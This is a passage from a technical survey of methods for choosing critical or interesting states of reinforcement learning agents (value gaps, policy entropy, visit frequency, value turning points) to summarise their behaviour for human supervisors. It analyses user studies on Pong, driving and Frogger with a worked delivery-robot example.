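where $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average action value in the state. Variance uses every action, as the best–mean gap does, but it treats good and bad outliers alike. A state with action values 10, 0, 0, 0 has a variance of 18.75, and so does a state with values 10, 10, 10, 0. In the first, only one action works, and in the second, only one action fails. Their best–mean gaps are 7.5 and 2.5. For the robot, variance selects the stair edge and the junction, the same pair as the best–worst gap, so it would not answer the complaint that the junction ranks above the door.

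Regret, the more interesting suggestion, usually means the reward lost by not acting in the best way. In a single state, it is the loss $\ell(s,a)$ from the action the agent takes, essentially the quantity that Li and colleagues multiply by the number of visits. Unlike the gaps and the variance, regret depends on what the agent does.

An agent that always takes its highest-valued action has zero regret in every state according to its own values, so all six of the robot's scores would be zero. With the true values, the robot's regret is 7 in the unfamiliar room, where it goes forward (worth 1) instead of left (worth 8), and zero everywhere else. Regret then identifies the state the manager needs to see, but only if someone supplies more accurate values than the robot's own.

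*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) describes a test like this. The tester, a person with their own value function, uses that function to find critical states, where the best–mean gap exceeds a threshold. The test checks whether the agent's action in each of those states is also a best action by the tester's values. In effect, it checks for regret where the tester considers mistakes serious. A tester may be able to compute such values for a board game or a small simulation. The building's manager could more realistically list a few dangerous places and watch the robot in each.

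### Reward scale and continuous actions

The same paper rejects the simpler test of comparing the critical states an agent reports with the tester's. Its reason is that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the gaps between an agent's action values can be arbitrarily large. Scaling up the rewards increases all these measures, as it does the best–worst gap. The ranking of states within one agent stays the same, but many more states then pass a fixed threshold, such as the one in Huang and colleagues' definition.

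The problem goes beyond scale. If the robot's designer had set the reward for the fall to -500, the robot would behave exactly as before, since it never goes back at the stairs, but the best–mean gap there would rise from 15.05 to 127.55. How much higher the stairs score than the door therefore depends on a penalty the designer chose, perhaps only to make training work.

Amitai and Amir needed to combine the values of two agents, so they rescaled each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1:

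$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q},$$

where the minimum and maximum cover all states and actions. This removes differences of scale, but the extremes set the new unit. The robot's values run from -50 to 10, a range of 60. If it also had one rare state worth -500, the range would be 510, and every other rescaled gap would shrink to less than an eighth of its former size.

For agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Huang and colleagues divide the range of actions into a finite set before they compute the average. The number of actions in the set affects the measures very differently. Suppose a car can steer up to 10 degrees either way, straight ahead is best, and each degree away from straight lowers the action's value by 10 points.

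| Steering settings | Best–worst | Best–second | Best–mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (every 5 degrees) | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 21 (every degree) | 100 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 201 (every tenth of a degree) | 100 | 1 | 50.2 |

As the grid gets finer, the best–mean gap settles near 50, while the best–second gap approaches zero because a fine grid always contains a setting almost identical to the best one. The best–second gap therefore has little meaning for continuous control unless the settings correspond to choices a person would regard as different. The best–mean gap depends on the range of turns allowed, so extending that range to 90 degrees would raise the gap without changing how the car drives.

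If an agent has learned only state values, Huang and colleagues suggest estimating each action's value by trying the action for one step from the state in question, then adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. This requires a simulator or some other way to return to the same state repeatedly.

### Multiplying the gap by closeness to the goal

A large gap between action values in one state may make no difference a few steps later. In an example from Amitai and Amir, one agent overtakes on the left and another on the right. Each considers the other's choice poor, but they end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement between two agents by comparing the values of the states they reach after several steps.

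Clifford and colleagues go further, since they rank complete runs by the average score of their steps. For the score itself they multiply the best–worst gap, $\Delta Q(s)$, by a second term:

$$I(s,a) = \Delta Q(s) \times R(s,a).$$

Here $R$ is what they call the "radical term", not the reward. Their preferred version estimates how close the agent is to its goal by dividing the state value by the value of the goal state, $R = |V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$. They compared it with four alternatives by ranking their training runs on each score. The table gives the averages of the top five runs for each score.

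| Term that multiplies the gap | Lunar lander: reward | Lunar lander: steps | Acrobot: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116.87 | 1,000 | -69.0 |
| Error in the value estimate at that step | 117.37 | 1,000 | -69.8 |
| State value, rescaled between its minimum and maximum | 120.59 | 1,000 | -69.0 |
| How certain the policy is | 121.27 | 871 | -72.2 |
| Advantage of the chosen action over the average one | 188.12 | 433.2 | -69.0 |
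| State value divided by the goal's value | 207.13 | 319.2 | -67.8 |

The improvement in the lunar lander is large. In Acrobot, the top five runs averaged 68.8 steps instead of 70, or six fewer steps in total, which could easily be chance.

The lunar lander result also doesn't establish that closeness to the goal is what helps. Two of the terms use the state value to measure closeness, and one of them scored hardly better than the plain gap. They differ in how they rescale the value. The successful version takes the absolute value, so a very bad state can count as very close to the goal. Suppose the robot is already slipping down the stairs, where grabbing the rail is worth -40 and letting go is worth -60. If the goal is worth 10, the term equals 4 and the score is $20 \times 4 = 80$, which is higher than the score of 60 at the stair edge, where the robot is still safe.

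The preferred term also doesn't answer their objection to the gap, that several good actions make a state less critical. The robot's state value is 10 at both the junction and the door, so the term gives both the same weight and the junction stays ahead, 10 to 8. A term that does reverse the order is the advantage of the chosen action over the average one, divided by the standard deviation of the action values. With that term, the door scores 13.9 and the junction 10.1.

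A more basic problem is that the comparison judged success by reward, and the score should favour runs with a high reward anyway. It multiplies by the state value, which is the agent's prediction of its future reward. Someone who wanted the best landing could sort the recorded runs by the reward they earned. The method itself uses the outcome in its last step, when it picks the run with the best result from those ranked highest. A ranking by state value alone would have indicated how much the gap contributes, but Clifford and colleagues did not report one.

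Favouring successful runs is a drawback for a person looking for an agent's weaknesses. For example, the robot might make two runs of 100 steps each. In one, it drives along the corridor and delivers a parcel, and the average score is 0.3. In the other, it spends 60 steps in the corridor and 40 with a dead battery. Those 40 steps have a gap of zero, so the average is 0.18, and the breakdown ranks below the uneventful delivery.

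Clifford and colleagues also tested the top run with forced deviations, a test that the run chosen by the plain gap had failed. Every deviation gave a worse result, in both environments. This is good evidence that the selected run was hard to improve by changing a single action, but it rests on one run per environment. They did not test viewers, so the study doesn't show whether people who watch such a run judge the agent more accurately. They also concede that the method is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality. Managers usually have to judge fully trained agents.

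## Policy entropy and critical states

Calculating any of the gaps requires a value for each action, which some agents never learn. Many of those agents do learn a probability for each action, and Huang and colleagues proposed a second way of finding critical states that uses only these probabilities. The choice of action in a state probably matters if the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions, and probably doesn't if the probability is spread evenly.

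Policy entropy measures that spread:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln |A|$, when all $|A|$ actions are equally likely. An agent that tosses a coin between two moves has an entropy of 0.69, whether those are its only moves or two out of nine. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, which always lies between 0 and 1:

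$$\bar{H}(s) = \frac{H(s)}{\ln |A|}.$$

A policy that chooses evenly between two actions has a normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum possible value) of 1 if those are the only actions available and 0.32 if there are nine. Huang and colleagues use plain entropy and define a state as critical if its entropy is below a threshold. When every state has the same number of actions, the two measures rank the states identically.

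### Why probabilities can reveal values

An agent has no reason to spread its probability over equally good actions unless its training rewards it for doing so. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by adding entropy to the reward. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \lambda H(s_t)\right)\right],$$

where $\lambda$, the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for more randomness. Such an agent learns to act randomly where the choice costs it little and deliberately where a wrong action costs a lot.

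A short calculation shows how this ties the probabilities to the action values. Take one state and treat its action values as fixed. The agent has to choose the probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) Q(s,a) + \lambda H(s)$. If it raises the probability of action $a$ slightly, the total changes at the rate $Q(s,a) - \lambda(\ln \pi(a \mid s) + 1)$. At the best set of probabilities, this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. So $Q(s,a) - \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is also the same for every action, which makes each probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

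$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)} = \frac{\exp(-\ell(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\ell(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

This formula is called a softmax. The second form uses the loss $\ell(s,a)$, the amount by which an action's value falls short of the best. The two forms are equal because subtracting the best value from every action value divides the numerator and denominator by the same number. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences in value relative to the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an action one point worse than the best is 37% as likely, and an action ten points worse is about 22,000 times less likely.

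The calculation covers one decision. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the same formula gives the best policy over many steps, except that the action values become "soft" values, which count the entropy the agent expects in later states as well as its reward. Many agents also train with a small entropy bonus to keep them exploring. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016) showed in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* that this training also settles on a softmax, with the weight of the bonus as the temperature. Their result is exact only if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action, and it holds approximately at best for a neural network.

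Inverting the formula shows that the difference between two actions' values equals the temperature times the difference between their log-probabilities, so in principle we can calculate the best–worst gap from the policy alone. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a version of this that counts a state as critical if the policy network's highest and lowest action scores are far enough apart. But a softmax agent at the stair edge would go back only about once in $10^{26}$ visits. No agent tries such an action often enough to learn its score precisely, so the recovered gap would depend mostly on how the network generalizes to cases missing from its training data.

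### The robot's entropies

Suppose the delivery robot keeps its estimated action values but chooses actions using the softmax formula at a temperature of 1. The table gives its action probabilities in per cent.

| State | Forward | Left | Right | Back | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow door | 99.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Junction with two good routes | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
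| Stair edge | 35.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Unfamiliar room, estimated | 53.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 7.2 | 0.84 |
| Corridor | 28.9 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 0.996 |
| Dead battery | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

With two clips, the manager would see the door and the junction. Ranking by any of the gaps would give a different pair. The stair edge is the most dangerous place in the building, but it comes third because three of the four actions there are safe.

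At this temperature, entropy mostly counts acceptable actions. If one action out of four is acceptable, the normalised entropy is close to 0. If two are, it is close to 0.5, and if three are, it is close to 0.79. How bad the other actions are hardly affects the score. The stair edge scores 0.79 when the fall is worth -50, and it would score the same if the fall were worth -500 or 0. Entropy therefore avoids the best–mean gap's dependence on the designer's choice of penalty. Adding the "shut down" action changes most of the scores but leaves the six states in the same order. However, entropy doesn't distinguish a fall down the stairs from a wasted trip, and that difference matters most to a manager worried about safety.

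Duplicate actions distort entropy, as they do the best–second gap. The extra "forward-left" move would raise the normalised entropy at the door from 0.007 to 0.43.

The ranking also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the stair edge has the lowest normalised entropy, 0.80, followed by the junction at 0.92 and the door at 0.95, so the manager would see the same two states as with the best–worst gap. At 0.01, every state except the dead battery has a normalised entropy below 0.001, and the stair edge has the highest of those five. Designers usually set the temperature to make training go well, without considering which clips a manager will see.

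### Where the link breaks

Ordinary training has no entropy term, which amounts to a temperature of zero. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the best policy is then deterministic, at least when the agent can observe the full state. Its entropy is zero both at the door and in the corridor, where the best action is better by a tenth of a point. Huang and colleagues warn that such a policy treats all states as critical, and they claim only that their approach suits policies trained with maximum-entropy methods.

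Even with that training, the soft values can favour the wrong action. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a small problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent picks a number between -1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if its next number is within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it does. The agent should therefore go to the good state.

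At a temperature of 1, and ignoring the discount, the soft value of the good state is $1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.61$, because only a narrow band of numbers is useful there. The soft value of the bad state is $-1 + \ln 2 = -0.31$, because the agent can be as random as it likes. The maximum-entropy policy therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. At the starting point, the policy spreads its probability almost evenly, so a summary of low-entropy states would leave out the choice that decides whether the agent can win anything.

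Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in simulated control tasks. In one state, where a fast car was about to leave the path it had to follow, the soft values favoured steering that took it further off, while plain values learned from the same experience favoured a small range of corrections that would bring it back. Across six tasks, the maximum-entropy algorithm did worse than a standard alternative in three that required precise control and better in the other three, so the effect depends strongly on the task.

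With continuous actions, a policy can have high entropy even in a state where the agent does the same thing almost every time. A steering policy typically gives a bell curve over all numbers, and the simulator clips any number outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. According to *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018), training usually ignores this clipping. Suppose the range is -1 to 1 and the car must turn fully left. If the policy's bell curve is centred on -5 with a standard deviation of 2, the simulator turns about 98% of its choices into the same full left turn. The curve still has an entropy of 2.11, while no distribution confined to the allowed range can exceed 0.69. Maximum-entropy training rewards the agent for this high entropy, which also makes the state look unimportant.

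Huang and colleagues found entropy less reliable than action values in practice, and give clipping as one reason. They don't report how often the two measures disagreed. Later measurements suggest that clipping can affect a policy severely. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used proximal policy optimisation, a popular training algorithm, to train a simulated leg with 80 muscles to walk. About 89% of the commands the muscles received were within 5% of a limit, and 82% of the curves had centres outside the allowed range. In the implementations that He and colleagues studied, the width of the curve also didn't depend on the state, so the unclipped curve had the same entropy in every state and that entropy couldn't be used to rank them.

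A program could instead measure the entropy of the executed action. He et al. show that this changes what the agent learns. They replaced clipping with a smooth limit and trained three versions of the policy. The share of commands near a limit was 71% when training rewarded the entropy of the curve before the limit was applied, 30% when it rewarded no entropy, and 19% when it rewarded the entropy of the executed action. However, this correction may not be enough for choosing which moments to show people. If the width of the curve is fixed, the entropy of the executed action is low wherever the centre is near a limit, so a car holding full throttle on an empty road would seem to be in a critical state.

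Finally, low entropy shows that training has settled on an action, but that action may not matter. An agent may also be undecided where a lot is at stake. In the unfamiliar room, the robot's estimates give a normalised entropy of 0.84, but the true values would give 0.14, and the room would rank second. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the states with the most influence on a web-search agent's results had higher entropy than the others.

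### What people can learn from an agent's critical states

Huang and colleagues wanted critical states to do more than show off an agent's skills. They assume a viewer who knows the task well and has their own idea of which states are critical. Before deciding whether to use the agent, the viewer looks at the states its policy treats as critical and at what it does in them. Three kinds of mismatch should worry the viewer:

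- A false positive is a state that is critical for the policy but not for the viewer, such as an empty pedestrian crossing where a car's policy insists on stopping.
- A false negative is a state that is critical for the viewer but not for the policy, such as a red light.
- A wrong action is a mistake in a state that both treat as critical.

The first two suggest that the agent has failed to learn something basic about the task, even if it made no mistake in the clips. Huang and colleagues also derive a rule for when a viewer who accepts the agent and then supervises it should step in. If the viewer doesn't think a state is critical, any action will do and the viewer needn't intervene. If both the viewer and the agent treat the state as critical, the viewer has already seen the agent handle such states and can leave it alone. If only the viewer does, the viewer should take control at once.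 A supervisor who hadn't seen the agent's critical states couldn't tell the last two cases apart.

False negatives are the weak point, because a viewer has to notice that something is missing, and with a small budget most critical states will be missing anyway. The robot's manager, shown only the door and the junction, might conclude that the robot doesn't know the stairs are dangerous, when in fact they are missing because it almost never goes back there. The unfamiliar room is also missing, but there the robot really doesn't know the danger. The manager can't tell these cases apart from the two clips. The rule for stepping in also depends on the viewer judging correctly and on the agent behaving in new critical states as it did in the ones shown. Huang and colleagues concede that their approach puts a heavy burden on the viewer, who must know the task and guess correctly which other states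 the policy treats as critical.

### Planted errors in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested whether people react to these mismatches. They used Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, and recruited 72 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at six positions and said which were critical. They agreed on two, in which the paddle had to move immediately to reach the ball. Each participant then learned about an agent in one of six ways. Five groups each saw a different hand-built set of critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others had one error: a missing important state, a mild false positive, a clear false positive, or a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games.

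People who saw the wrong action trusted the agent less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help ($p < 0.0001$ for all three). They were also more likely to say they would take control in one of the two critical positions ($p = 0.05$) and in a mildly critical position ($p < 0.01$).

False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower any of the ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but that could easily be chance ($p = 0.11$). Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt. With about a dozen people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Its clearest finding is that people lose trust in an agent when they see it make a mistake, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of critical states.

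Seeing a correct set did not reassure people much either. Almost half of those who saw one would still have taken control in a critical position, even though they had just seen the agent act correctly in a similar position.

### Two driving policies

In the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated motorway seen from above, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The car could only steer, and many crashes were unavoidable because it couldn't brake. On average, the better policy crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640. These rates are close, but the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

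Sixty people each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, chosen from clusters of similar states to avoid repetition. Another group watched each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw what each policy did in random states. The better policy's ten critical states all looked sensible, while two of the worse policy's were false positives. Participants then rated the policies and said how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

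| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking control: effect of what people saw | $F(2,57) = 5.57$, $p = 0.006$ |
| Taking control: whether the difference between policies depended on what people saw | $F(2,777) = 5.30$, $p = 0.005$ |
| Trust: whether the difference between policies depended on what people saw | $F(2,57) = 2.37$, $p = 0.1$ |
| Agreement with the policy's critical states, among those who saw them: better against worse policy | $F(1,19) = 7.92$, $p = 0.01$ |

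The second row shows the main result. Of the three groups, only the people who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one in follow-up comparisons ($p = 0.001$). They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant in the follow-up comparisons.

The evidence on taking control is probably weaker than its $p$-value suggests. The test's 777 degrees of freedom come from counting 840 answers separately, though they came from only 60 people, each judging two policies in seven situations. The analysis allows for some people being readier to intervene than others, but not for a person disliking one policy and so giving seven similar answers about it. The trust ratings don't have this problem because each person rated each policy once, and the difference in trust was not significant.

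Seeing critical states also made people trust both policies more. In all seven critical situations, including two that the worse policy couldn't handle, people who had seen a policy's critical states were less likely to take control from it than people in the other two groups. So the clips helped people tell the policies apart, but also made them less ready to take over from the worse policy when intervention was needed.

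Neither study tested entropy for choosing states. The Pong sets were built by hand. For the driving study, Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 actions and computed critical states from the learned action values. The results are therefore evidence about the best–mean gap combined with the clustering.

### Good policies with odd critical states

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed people the states with the lowest entropy. Their agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid, and it usually failed if it started in another. People watched ten videos of it starting in the room it knew, and then had to pick out its behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos, so guessing would give 33% correct. People who had seen the lowest-entropy states scored 15%, and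 people who had seen random runs scored 4%. People who had watched the agent start from varied places it would not normally reach scored 36%.

Only ten people saw each kind of video, and the three groups did not differ significantly on a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed. Still, scores so far below guessing suggest that the first two kinds of video misled people, who saw an agent doing well and expected that to continue. Low-entropy states are picked from recordings of the agent, so this method can't show a situation the agent never met. In *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend critical states when there are too many states to watch, and states the robot doesn't visit naturally when it will be used in conditions that differ from training.

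Huang and colleagues also leave open whether people who know a task should trust a policy that performs very well in training but has critical states that make no sense to them. They suspect not, because odd critical states suggest that the policy has not really learned the task and will fail in situations outside its training. Neither of their studies tests this, since the policy with odd critical states in the driving study was also the worse driver. Critical states can also look odd for reasons unrelated to how well the agent understands the task. At a temperature of 0.01, the corridor ranks as more critical than the stairs, although the robot's action values are exactly right in both places.

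## Interestingness: frequency, certainty, turning points and sequences

The gaps and policy entropy all score a state by the choice the agent faces there, so the manager never sees the robot's dead battery. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes a program that scores the agent's experience as well as its decisions. The program keeps statistics on everything the agent has encountered and uses them to find interestingness elements, types of moment likely to help a person understand the agent, such as a rare state or a low point in value.

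The statistics are easy to collect. The program counts how often the agent was in state $s$, written $n(s)$, how often it took action $a$ there, $n(s,a)$, and how often that action then led to state $s'$, $n(s,a,s')$. Dividing two of these counts gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

The program also needs the state value $V(s)$, which it takes to be the highest action value in the state.

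Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio had already sketched the framework in a 2019 workshop paper, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*. The framework analyses the task, then the agent's behaviour, and then combines the results. Sequeira and Gervasio tested four of its dimensions on viewers.

| Dimension | What it uses | Moments it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | $n(s)$ | The most and least visited states |
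| Execution certainty | $n(s,a)$ | States where the agent nearly always did the same thing, or often did different things |
| Transition value | $V(s)$ and $n(s,a,s')$ | Local minima and maxima of value |
| Sequence | $V(s)$ and $n(s,a,s')$ | The likeliest route from a minimum to a maximum |

### Visit frequency

A state is frequent if $n(s)$ is above a chosen threshold and infrequent if $n(s)$ is below another. A program can also take the $k$ most or least visited states. For the delivery robot, the two most frequent states are the corridor (800 visits per 1,000 steps) and the junction (100), and the two least frequent are the unfamiliar room (4) and the dead battery (6). If the manager has time for only one clip of each kind, they see the corridor and the unfamiliar room.

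Among the earlier rules, only the best–second gap picked the unfamiliar room, and that was mostly luck. Frequency picks it for a good reason, because estimates for rarely visited states improve slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, four visits with the same action and the same result move the estimate for that action only about a third of the way from the starting guess to the right value, and the other three actions keep their starting guesses. Counting visits doesn't use the action values, so errors in them can't affect the ranking.

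But a count doesn't measure what is at stake. The robot visits the stair edge, the most dangerous place in the building, 30 times per 1,000 steps, which is neither common nor rare enough for either pair of clips to include it. Sequeira and Gervasio also point out that a state can be rare for opposite reasons. The agent may not have explored it enough, or it may have learned to avoid it because something bad happened there. The manager should worry about the unfamiliar room and be glad that the battery rarely dies, but the two counts are almost the same.

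Frequent states resemble what a viewer would see in random clips, and they can make a competent agent look better than it is. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) compares similar rules for a different problem, choosing which recorded states to label with rewards when nobody can label them all. In a game with a paddle and a ball, choosing states by how often they occurred captured more reward than choosing uniformly, because the paddle was often lined up with the ball in the recorded play, but uniform choice covered a wider range of situations.

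The counts depend heavily on how the agent represents its situation. If the robot's state included its exact position and the corridor had 200 positions, each would get about four visits per 1,000 steps, so an ordinary piece of corridor would be as rare as the unfamiliar room. An agent that sees raw camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice, which makes plain counting useless.

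The same thresholds also work on the other two counts, which can reveal events that state visits alone don't. Suppose the robot goes forward at the narrow door 60 times and hits the frame twice. The collision is rare, with $n(s,a,s') = 2$, even though the door isn't a rare state and going forward isn't a rare action there.

### Certain and uncertain executions

Execution certainty measures how evenly the agent spread its actions in a state, from nearly always taking the same action (certain) to taking many different ones (uncertain). It is the normalised entropy from the previous section, computed from the proportions of actions the agent actually took, $n(s,a)/n(s)$, instead of the probabilities in its current policy.

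Entropy calculated from an agent's past actions can be very different from the entropy of its current policy. Suppose an agent visits a state 1,000 times. During the first 400 visits, early in its training, it tries four actions equally often, and after that it always goes forward. It has gone forward 700 times and taken each of the other actions 100 times, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.68. Its current policy has an entropy of zero in that state. Sequeira and Gervasio consider this difference an advantage, because the history shows which situations were hard to learn. But a viewer can't tell whether the agent is still undecided or only took a long time to decide.

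Huang and colleagues treated low entropy as a sign that a state matters. Sequeira and Gervasio instead take low entropy as a sign that the agent has learned well and high entropy as an opportunity for a person to help, and they consider both worth showing.

Entropy calculated from the actions an agent has taken is unreliable for rarely visited states. If the agent has visited a state only once, it has taken only one action there, so the entropy is zero whatever its policy. Unless it requires a minimum number of visits, a program would list the least visited states among those where the agent is most certain.

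### Turning points in value

A local minimum is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state the agent has reached from it in one step. A local maximum is a state whose value is no lower than any of them. If $T(s)$ is the set of next states the agent has observed after $s$, the two conditions are

$$V(s) \le V(s') \ \text{ for every } s' \in T(s), \qquad V(s) \ge V(s') \ \text{ for every } s' \in T(s).$$

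Take five states in a ring, where the agent can step to either neighbour.

| State | Value | Values of its neighbours | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 and 1 | Neither |
| B | 1 | 4 and 5 | Local minimum |
| C | 5 | 1 and 9 | Neither |
| D | 9 | 5 and 6 | Local maximum |
| E | 6 | 9 and 4 | Neither |

The definition uses only the order of neighbouring values, so, unlike the gaps, it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But a modest error in one state can create false turning points. If the agent overestimates A at 6.1, A becomes a local maximum and E becomes a local minimum. Missing experience can also create them. If the agent has stepped from E to A but never from E to D, E counts as a maximum because the only next state observed has a lower value.

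Suppose the delivery robot reaches every other state from the corridor and always returns there afterwards. The dead battery, at -50, and the unfamiliar room, which the robot estimates at 6, are then minima, and the manager sees these two if the lowest values are shown first. The corridor, the junction, the door and the stair edge all have a value of 10. Because of these ties, the junction, the door and the stair edge each count as both a minimum and a maximum. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge a related limit, that minima and maxima become indistinguishable if an agent gives all its states high values.

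They describe maxima as subgoals, where the agent would rather stay than go elsewhere, and minima as situations it badly wants to avoid. This isn't quite what the definition picks out. If the values are exact and each action has one certain outcome, then $V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the reward for the agent's next step and $s'$ is the state it leads to. At a maximum, $V(s) \ge V(s')$, so

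$$r \ge (1-\gamma)\,V(s').$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, a state can be a maximum only if the step out of it earns at least 1. When values are positive, a maximum is therefore usually the state just before a reward, which the agent earns by leaving. A minimum may be the state furthest from any reward, with nothing wrong there.

### Sequences from a minimum to a maximum

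A single moment shows little about how an agent gets out of difficulty. The sequence element shows the whole route from a state of interest to a local maximum. In the experiment with viewers, the route always started at a local minimum, but it could also start at a rare or uncertain state.

To find the route, the program treats the observed states as points in a network, with a link wherever the agent has moved from one to another. The probability of following a route $s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_n, s_n$, given the actions along it, is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

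$$p(s_0, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{P}(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i).$$

The sum printed here in the preprint is probably a mistake, because a sum of probabilities isn't a probability and would favour long, unlikely routes. A route with one step of probability 0.9 has a sum of 0.9, while a route with three steps of probability 0.5 has a sum of 1.5, although the agent completes the longer route only one time in eight. Sequeira and Gervasio search with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. It finds the most likely route if each link has the length $-\ln \hat{P}$, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

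When an agent can reach several maxima, the program picks the one with the largest product of probability and value, $p(s_0, s_n)V(s_n)$. It would choose a maximum worth 5 that the agent reaches with probability 0.8 over one worth 9 that it reaches with probability 0.3, since 4.0 is more than 2.7. Taken literally, this rule goes wrong when values are negative. If two maxima are each worth -10 and the agent reaches one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the products are -9 and -1, so the program would show the route the agent rarely takes.

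### Three Frogger players

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements with the video game Frogger. The player moves a frog across a road full of cars, over a strip of grass and then across a river by jumping on logs, until it reaches a lily pad at the top of the screen. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lily pads, and then the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, the frog falls in the river, a log carries it off the screen or the player uses up 100 moves without finishing the level.

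Each agent's state recorded only what was next to the frog in each of the four directions. There were six possibilities for each direction, such as a car, a log or nothing, so at most 1,296 states were possible, and each agent encountered between 194 and 390 of them. All three agents trained with Q-learning for 2,000 games and then played 2,000 test games. Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately gave two of them a flaw. The high-vision agent noticed cars from two to three times as far away as the optimised agent, which made it too cautious. The fear-water agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200. Its action values also started at 0, while those of the others started at 5,000, which encouraged them to explore.

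| Agent | Average level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.7 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.2 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.0 |

The high-vision agent usually ran out of moves because it spent so long on the road. The fear-water agent could cross the road but wouldn't jump onto a log, so it never finished a level and lost all three lives in every game.

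The turning points matched the arithmetic above. For the optimised agent, the maxima were places on a log facing a lily pad, one step before the reward of 5,000. Its minima were the bottom corners and the place where each new frog appears, whether the last frog had died or had just reached a lily pad. A route from a minimum to a maximum therefore crossed roughly the whole screen.

The program gathered its statistics from all 4,000 games but took clips only from the test games, to avoid showing mistakes that the agents had made while exploring. Each clip lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, with the chosen moment in the middle. If there were more candidates than places, a rule kept clips from different stages of the game. Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven types of summary:

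- Six used a single element: maxima, minima, certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent states. Each had four clips.
- Three mixed the two extremes of one dimension, with two clips of each.
- One had a clip of each of the six elements.
- One showed a single sequence of up to 80 steps, about as long as four clips.

They recruited 82 people through Mechanical Turk and dropped five who did badly on a quiz about the rules or rushed through the survey. Each of the remaining 77 saw six of the eleven types, chosen at random, so 36 to 50 people judged each type. The videos of the three agents appeared side by side without scores, and the instructions called the agents "players" so that people would think they were human. Viewers marked the parts of the screen where each player spent the most time and where it needed practice. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the player could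 reach advanced levels and that it needed help.

### What viewers understood

To check whether viewers compared the three agents correctly, Sequeira and Gervasio used a softmax to turn the average ratings into a probability distribution over the agents. They did the same with the agents' actual results, using the average level for the first statement and the lives lost per game for the second. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

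| Summary | Divergence for "can reach advanced levels" | Divergence for "needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
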